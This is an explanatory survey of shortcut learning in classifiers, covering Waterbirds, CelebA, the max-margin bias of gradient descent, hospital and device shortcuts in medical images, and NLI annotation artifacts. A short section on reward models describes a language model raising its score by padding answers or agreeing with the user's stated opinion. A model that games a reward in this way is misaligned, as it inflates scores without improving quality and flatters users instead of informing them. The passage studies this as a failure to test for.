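# Shortcut learning and spurious features in overparameterised models

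## What a shortcut is and how training chooses among solutions

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a classifier bases its predictions on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. In the standard example, a model learns from labelled photographs to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of trees. The model can therefore classify most of the photographs correctly by using either the bird or the background, but it has to use the bird to classify a gull in a forest correctly.

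The bird's body is the core feature here because it determines the label wherever the picture comes from. The background is the shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data, but the correlation can change or vanish elsewhere. Which feature is core and which is the shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that someone sorting the same pictures by habitat would need the background, and the bird would be the unreliable cue.

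Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background agrees with the label in the majority groups (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), which make up a share p of the training examples. It points to the wrong label in the minority groups (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water), which contain k training examples. Because a good average can hide failure on rare groups, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

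### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird task into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background and 5% on the other. In the test set, they split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds so that there would be enough examples of the combinations that were rare in training to measure accuracy on them.

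Their second image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the shortcut is gender. Nobody staged this correlation; it comes with the photographs. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
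| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, p is 0.95 and k is 240. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures and exactly half of the test pictures.

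The terms "majority" and "minority" fit CelebA less neatly. The rule "women are blond, men are not" would be right on only 55% of the training faces, because non-blond women are the largest group. Gender only makes blond hair more or less likely, since about 24% of the women and about 2% of the men are blond. The group researchers worry about is the 1,387 blond men, for whom gender is the most misleading.

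Sagawa and colleagues took a common image network, ResNet-50, that had been pretrained on other photographs, and trained it on each dataset with empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This is the standard method, which uses gradient descent to minimise the average loss over all training examples. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. A small group has little effect on average accuracy. They weighted the Waterbirds average by the group proportions in the training set, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the pictures, so a model could misclassify all of those and lose little more than a percentage point.

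### The name and its relatives

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped together problems that different communities had studied separately. The paper defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Unlike an overfitted rule, which fails even on new data from the same source as the training data, a shortcut fails only when the source changes.

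In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, the stars in the training images always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Position and shape both predict the label perfectly in the training images (k is zero), so something besides the data determines which rule the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to position.

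"Spurious correlation" is an older and more statistical term than "shortcut". Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a property of the data, and say a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on one. Most authors also use "shortcut" for the feature itself, whether or not a model uses it. "Clever Hans" comes from animal psychology. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to classifiers, including one that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

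Researchers agree on the terms, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. This is partly because the same terms cover two quite different situations.

### Informative and uninformative shortcuts

Sometimes the core feature is noisy, and the shortcut supplies information about the label that the core feature lacks. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built synthetic data of this kind. Each example has 100 core coordinates, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. It also has 100 shortcut coordinates, each equal to the shortcut's value (also +1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shortcut's value matches the label in 90% of training examples.

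With these settings, averaging the core coordinates reduces their noise to a standard deviation of 1, and the sign of that average gives the right label about 84% of the time. The shortcut coordinates reveal the shortcut's value almost without error, and that value alone gives the right label 90% of the time. The best combination of the two is right about 93% of the time. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution therefore uses the shortcut, but it is right only about 46% of the time on the minority groups, slightly below chance. If standard training finds this predictor, it has worked as designed, and the fault is in choosing the training distribution as the target.

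Discarding such a shortcut may not be desirable. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) observes that a predictor restricted to the core feature loses accuracy wherever the shortcut is informative, and proposes a method for relearning how to use the shortcut in each new setting from unlabelled examples.

In the other situation, the core feature determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information once the core feature is known. The best predictor on the training distribution is then also the best one everywhere else. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, put Waterbirds and CelebA in this category. The bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, and the hair colour in the picture determines whether the hair is blond. A model could drive its training loss to zero with the core feature alone,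 but standard training produces models that depend on the background or on gender. This dependence is harder to explain than in the first situation, because the shortcut tells the model nothing more about the label.

The distinction affects which features count as spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information once the model is in use. This definition fits the noisy case exactly, but it would imply that the background in Waterbirds, as Puli and colleagues read the dataset, is not a spurious feature.

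Their reading is open to some doubt, because a person may be able to tell the label from the bird's body while a network's layers extract only a blurred version of it. In the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, for instance, a simple classifier could use only the features produced by a fixed, pretrained network, so the core feature may well have been noisy even if the photograph was clear. The objection is weaker for a network that can adjust all its layers. With a different training objective and tuned regularisation, a ResNet-50 in the 2019 experiments reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It could evidently extract most of the information about the bird, much of which standard training left unused.

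### Loss, margin and the supply of perfect solutions

We start with a linear model to show how training can prefer one perfect solution to another. The model multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The margin of an example is its label times this total, so a correct prediction has a positive margin that grows with the model's confidence.

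The logistic loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). At a margin of −2, a confident mistake, the loss is about 2.13. It is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a model that already classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights.

A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its theory with a small dataset of this kind. Its decisive points are two examples of class +1, at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and their mirror images of class −1, at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The weights (2, 0) use only the first coordinate and give margins of 1 and 3, while the weights (0.5, 0.5) use both coordinates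 equally and give all four points a margin of 1. Both sets of weights classify these points correctly, but they classify a new example at (0.5, −1) differently, with outputs of +1 and −0.25 respectively. The training loss does not determine which direction is chosen, because multiplying either set of weights by ten brings its average loss below 0.0001.

Large models can fit their training data perfectly in many ways. A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training example, including those it can fit only by memorising their individual noise. In the extreme case, three examples lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Whatever their labels, a linear model can use them as its three weights and give each example a margin of 1. Each weight then fits only one training example and does not help with new ones.

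Something similar appears to happen in Waterbirds. The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test pictures had correctly classified 100% of the training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It could have done this by recognising waterbirds in general, or by using the background for the majority groups and memorising the exceptions. The test accuracy suggests that it relied more on the second method.

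Even a small model can separate the data if the core feature determines the label and the model can extract that feature linearly. A single weight is then enough, and additional coordinates only add other ways to separate the data.

### What gradient descent converges to

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. On separable data the weights grow without bound, but Soudry and colleagues proved that their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weight norm (the length of the weight vector) among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Equivalently, its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. In the four-point example, the weight vector (0.5, 0.5) has norm 0.71 and (2, 0) has norm 2, so the max-margin classifier is the one that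 uses both coordinates.

The mechanism is in the tail of the loss, where each example pulls the weights towards itself (or away, if its label is −1) with a force of roughly exp(−m), where m is its current margin. Suppose training has reached the weights (10, 0). The example at (0.5, 1.5) then has a margin of 5 and the one at (1.5, 0.5) a margin of 15, so the first pulls about 22,000 times as strongly. That pull raises the second weight three times as fast as the first, so the weight vector turns. It stops turning when it points along (1, 1), where the two margins are equal and the pulls balance. In larger datasets, the examples nearest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine the final direction in the same way, and the influence of all others fades.

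Formally, after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. In the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The theorem holds from any starting point, for any sufficiently small step size, and for any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail. No term in the loss mentions margins or norms. The preference comes from the procedure, and for that reason researchers speak of an implicit bias.

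This matters because the loss alone does not determine which solution training reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the maximum margin the same role as the minimum norm in linear regression, which is to identify one solution among infinitely many with zero training error. The maximum-margin criterion depends only on the size of the weights needed to push every training example past the same threshold, not on whether a feature is core or shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that a shortcut can sometimes make those weights smaller.

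Convergence to this solution is very slow. The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, while the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues observed a similar drift in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training error fell from 0.07% to zero, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5, and the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The improvement in validation error is small, and the experiment cannot establish that a growing margin caused it.

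The max-margin limit would explain little about real classifiers if training could not get near it in practice. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, finds that the weights roughly align with the max-margin direction much earlier than the asymptotic rate suggests. In two simulations, the direction of the weights settled quickly while their norm kept growing. However, for inputs of length at most 1 and a dataset margin of 0.25, the proof only guarantees alignment to within about 60 degrees.

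The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that for small ε, Adam first comes close to maximising a different margin, one that measures the weights by their largest entry instead of their length. It approaches the ordinary max-margin classifier only much later. If the step sizes shrink slowly enough, Adam's updates begin to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε), but the classifier takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε to approach the max-margin one. At a common default, ε = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε) is about 18 and 1/ε is 100 million.

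The theory is less complete for deep networks. The theorem applies directly to the last layer if the features below it have stopped changing and separate the classes. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026) recounts that they also measured steadily growing margins in networks trained on standard image sets. The extended result still concerns the norm of the parameters. Soudry and colleagues caution that many different solutions can share the smallest norm in a nonlinear network, and that it is generally unclear what a small norm implies about the function the network computes.

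## Documented cases in images, medicine and language

Researchers deliberately built the correlation into Waterbirds. In most documented cases, the correlation was an unintended result of how people collected the data, such as where they mounted a camera, which hospital supplied the scans, or how a paid writer produced sentences quickly. Ordinary test data contain the same correlation, so to detect the shortcut, researchers have to find or build a test in which the shortcut and the core feature predict different labels.

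### Animals, places and textures

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one spot and take a picture when they detect heat or motion. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 of these images, covering 15 classes of animal at 20 locations in the American Southwest. The animal is the core feature, but the location can serve as a shortcut. Each location has its own mix of species and a background that hardly changes between pictures, so a network can predict the animal fairly well from the background.

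"Recognition in Terra Incognita" (Beery et al., 2018) describes a network trained to identify animals in camera-trap images from ten locations. It misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine others. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in the animals probably doesn't explain the difference. An informal test in the same paper suggests that the scenery does. A commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

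Cropping out most of the background gives some idea of how much it matters. Beery and colleagues had workers draw a box around every animal, and trained another network on the contents of the boxes. Its error was 8.14% at the familiar locations and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap was 11 percentage points, down from 22 with whole images, although part of that gain may come from the animal now filling the frame. The relative increase in error was larger with crops, at 140% compared with 115% for whole images. A new location also brings a different camera, flash, angle and distance, any of which could have hurt the network trained on crops. The experiment shows that accuracy depends on the location, but it cannot separate the effect of the background from the effects of other things that change with location.

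Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, isolated a single pair of cues instead. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape belongs to one class and whose texture belongs to another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and made the images only from pictures that all four had classified correctly. Human observers, given no hint about which cue to use, chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. ResNet-50, the network in the Waterbirds experiments, chose it in 22.1%, and the other three chose it in 17.2% to 42.9%. Many answers, from people as well as networks, matched neither cue.

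Geirhos and colleagues made texture uninformative by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of the original images, but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. Some of that fall may be due to unfamiliarity, since networks often do badly on images unlike any in their training data. Two further results make texture the more likely explanation. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an object's outline, still reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet by the same measure. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary ones, and chose the shape in 81% of the images where shape and texture conflicted. The architecture could therefore use shape, but ordinary photographs could be classified fairly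 well without it.

It is debatable whether texture is a shortcut, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, while a pasture is only the background to a cow. Texture does fit the definition in one respect, since it stops predicting the label in some pictures that people recognise easily. When Geirhos and colleagues filled the outlines of objects with solid black, people recognised the objects much better than the networks did.

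### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they come from

In medical imaging, the spurious feature can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and the software that labelled its images also counted a case as positive when a radiologist had only raised the possibility of pneumonia.

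Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

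Recognising the hospital accounts for most of the network's higher AUC on the pooled test. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the lungs at all, already gives an AUC of 0.861 on that test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on one hospital at a time, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did about as well in Indiana as within either of these hospitals, which had supplied its training data, so it had not become worse at reading lungs there.

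To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set contained the same overall share of pneumonia, 5%, but divided it differently between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each set:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
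| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals have equal rates of pneumonia, knowing the hospital does not help predict the diagnosis, and the two AUCs agree. In the most unequal sets, the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The networks exceeded that, so they must have combined it with something in the images that relates to pneumonia. The rise in the third column is well established, but the fall in the last column is less certain because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for that column overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 in the first row and from 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced row.

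Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

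Using X-rays from only one hospital does not remove the problem. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards than in its emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and another network told the two departments apart without a mistake in 6,254 portable X-rays. The researchers discovered how it did this only when they looked through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed.

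*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A network can label every image in such a training set correctly by detecting any systematic difference between the sources. In the terms used for Waterbirds, p is 1 and k is 0.

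DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that seemed less prone to shortcuts because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. However, the negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives were taken later at several hospitals. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources. When each network was tested on the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76.

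A fall of this size could have a cause other than shortcut learning. X-rays that authors choose for publication probably show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

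Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with classifiers, called "detectives", that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative cases, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives detected usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three supplied the positive images for DeGrave's Spanish dataset, on which networks learned shortcuts. The two findings are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took the negative images from elsewhere, and because each detective can detect only the property it was built for.

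### Traces of the device and the file

Unlike the metal token, some shortcuts are not obvious to a person looking at the image. Yesil (2026), in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, describes a *Scientific Reports* study of photoacoustic imaging, which sends light into tissue and detects the ultrasound that comes back. The images came from four machines and two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. A classifier identified the individual machine with 100% accuracy, even among machines of the same model. When the researchers made the choice of machine correlate with health status, networks trained to diagnose the disease relied on the machine's signature. Small studies are particularly vulnerable because a team may well scan its healthy volunteers on one device and its patients on another.

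Large pretrained models encode similar traces from everyday photographs. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. Developers usually leave a pretrained encoder unchanged and build search engines or classifiers on top of it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, including vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn by matching pictures with their captions.

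Ramos and colleagues first tested whether the embeddings contain information about how a picture was made or saved. They saved ImageNet pictures at six levels of JPEG compression and trained a linear classifier to identify the level from the embedding alone. With the best vision-language models, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The camera was harder to identify. To stop the classifier from inferring it from the subject of the photograph, they blanked out the central 95% of each picture. Using embeddings of the remaining border, the classifier still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every vision-language model and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance.

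The researchers then tested whether the compression information in the embeddings interferes with recognition, since it would be harmless if nothing depended on it. They classified each test picture by a vote among the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. Changing the compression of all the training pictures together made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when training pictures of the right class had a different compression level from the test picture and those of the wrong classes had the same level. A standard robustness test, which degrades every test picture in the same way, would not reveal this problem, because it only appears when compression is correlated with class.

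To test whether the camera affects image encoders, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and in the same conditions. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to find the other in a collection. All the encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. An encoder that ranked the right photograph first almost every time in the easier condition could drop below 85% in the harder one. The scenes were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the camera.

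Vision-language models were the most sensitive to fine traces in images, and models trained without labels or captions were generally the least. Models of the second kind are trained on heavily distorted copies of each picture, which may teach them to ignore such traces. Ramos and colleagues trained a vision-language model with and without these distortions and found that the distortions reduced the traces.

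A later paper from the same two universities, *Invisible Shortcuts*, tests whether encoders learn these traces because they help with the training task. The Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 describes the experiments in *你的相机型号，正在悄悄告诉AI你拍的是什么* (2026). In photographs from the web, camera settings correlate with subject. For example, pictures of football tend to have long focal lengths, and pictures of birds have different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. To control the strength of such a correlation, the researchers assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of pictures that followed the assignment. A network that detected the setting could then narrow the choice to about 45 classes.

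As the link between class and JPEG setting grew stronger, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures did better on test pictures with the same link. Its accuracy on normal test pictures held steady while the link was weak but fell once it was strong. Its embeddings also contained more information about the JPEG setting, and about the camera brand and aperture, which the researchers had not changed. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine traces in general. The researchers found a similar pattern in a vision-language model trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, which was most easily distracted and least accurate when they had strengthened the link between captions and settings.

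Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool that looks for attributes in medical datasets that models could use as shortcuts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, the tool, G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), rated image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes in an image dataset. In a set of health records, it rated clinical specialty as riskier than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. The same article describes a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate malignant lesions with the pen marks clinicians make around them, and that produced 40% more false positives when marks were present. An audit can flag an attribute that nobody would have thought to check, such as image width,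 but finding out whether a model uses that attribute requires testing the trained model.

### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, neutral if possibly true, and contradiction if definitely false. The core feature is the relation between the two sentences, so neither should be enough on its own to predict the label.

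Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large datasets for natural language inference, producing one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found habits in how they did this. To contradict a premise, workers often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". For a neutral hypothesis they invented a reason or a purpose, and for an entailed one they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged these habits. In SNLI's worked example, the premise describes two dogs running through a field, the entailed hypothesis calls them "animals outdoors", and the neutral one adds "to catch a stick".

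Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

This proves that the hypotheses contain a shortcut, but a model given both sentences might not use it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI examples from the same genres as the training data, it scored 87.6% on the easy ones and 64.1% on the hard ones.

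They concluded that the models rely heavily on the shortcut, but the evidence allows a milder reading. Hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the wording of the hypothesis. They are by construction the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that had learned only the same clues would have scored close to zero on them. The full model scored 72.7%, so it was also making considerable use of the premise.

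McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a test that leaves less room for interpretation. They suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the judge paid the actor. They wrote templates for this rule and for two narrower versions of it, and generated 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which the rules get right and half wrong. The dataset is called HANS. The model in the table is BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on MultiNLI, where it had a test accuracy of 84%:

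| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is ... | MultiNLI training examples that support / contradict it | BERT on HANS where the rule is right | BERT on HANS where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

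Guessing between entailment and non-entailment would give 50% in each of the last two columns, so BERT did far worse than chance wherever the rule fails. Three other models, which had no pretraining, mostly scored close to zero there. Linguists who did not know the purpose of the study got 97% right on these sentences, and crowd workers got 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the answer was entailment, so their mistakes did not come from the rule.

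The middle column gives the shortcut's majority and minority groups. For word overlap, p is 0.89 and k is 261, in a training set of 392,702 examples. Even 261 is an overestimate of the evidence against the rule, because in 133 of those examples the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle these with another crude rule, "answer contradiction if a negation has disappeared", so only the other 128 require anything else.

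McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures more to the training data than to the models. Earlier work had shown that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subject from object, yet it misclassified every HANS example that only swapped the two. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT scored 100% on new examples from the same templates. BERT could therefore represent what the task requires, but MultiNLI had provided too little training signal for it to do so.

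That experiment also accidentally created a new shortcut. In one variant, the extra examples included passive premises that do not entail the hypothesis but no passive premises that do. BERT then misclassified every case in which a passive premise does entail the hypothesis, although it had classified all of them correctly before. It had probably learned to predict non-entailment whenever the premise was passive.

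Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used three language models instead of crowd workers to write the hypotheses, and classifiers that saw only those hypotheses again reached high accuracy. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing patterns that differ somewhat from people's. SNLI is still in use and still contains its original clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions and relied on the words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

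### Answer pairs and reward models

Reward models also compare texts, and they directly influence how chatbots behave. Developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. A reward model learns from these preferences to score answers, and the developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores.

Although its output is a score, a reward model is a classifier of answer pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual model of preferences says that a person chooses A with probability

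P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The standard way to fit a reward model's scores is to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−m)) over all pairs of answers, where m is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. This is the logistic loss from the previous section, with m as the margin. If the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the reward model is a linear classifier whose inputs are the differences between the two answers' features.

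For a reward model, the core feature is the quality of the answer, and length is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of the pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has an average loss of 0.693. One that uses only length, scoring the longer answer 0.85 points higher, has a loss of 0.611. The minority group is the 30% of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. Agreement with the user's stated opinion can become a shortcut in the same way if people tend to choose answers that agree with them.

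Both shortcuts are informative because human preferences are a noisy measure of quality, and the most accurate reward model would use them. They do damage at the next stage, when the language model can gain the 0.85 points by writing more, whether or not the extra text adds anything. Its answers then no longer show the relation between length and quality that held in the original pairs. One can test for these shortcuts by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and checking whether its score rises, or by reversing the opinion in the user's question while keeping the answer fixed and checking whether the score changes.

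### Heat maps and controlled changes

The evidence in these cases varies in strength. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital shows that something in the model fails to carry over, but not what. A model that stays accurate may still be using a shortcut, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect whether an X-ray was taken from the front or the back, even in a dataset they weren't trained on. If sicker patients everywhere tend to have the same type of X-ray, a model can use the type as a shortcut and still pass an external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and be useless for patients who have not yet been treated.

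Researchers often look for the responsible feature with a heat map (also called a saliency map), which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients. It blends the X-ray x with a randomly chosen COVID-negative X-ray x′ from the training data, and measures how strongly the output f responds to a tiny change in each pixel of the blend. It then multiplies that response by the difference between the two X-rays at the pixel, and averages over many blends:

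φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where i is the pixel and α, the proportion of x in the blend, varies at random between 0 and 1. Some of the resulting maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm.

Such a map suggests where to look but does not settle what the network uses there. A bright patch over the lungs might reflect disease or the exposure settings of one hospital's scanner. The calculation also relies on blends of two X-rays, which are unlike any image the network will process in practice, and it does not test the effect of replacing the marker with a different one.

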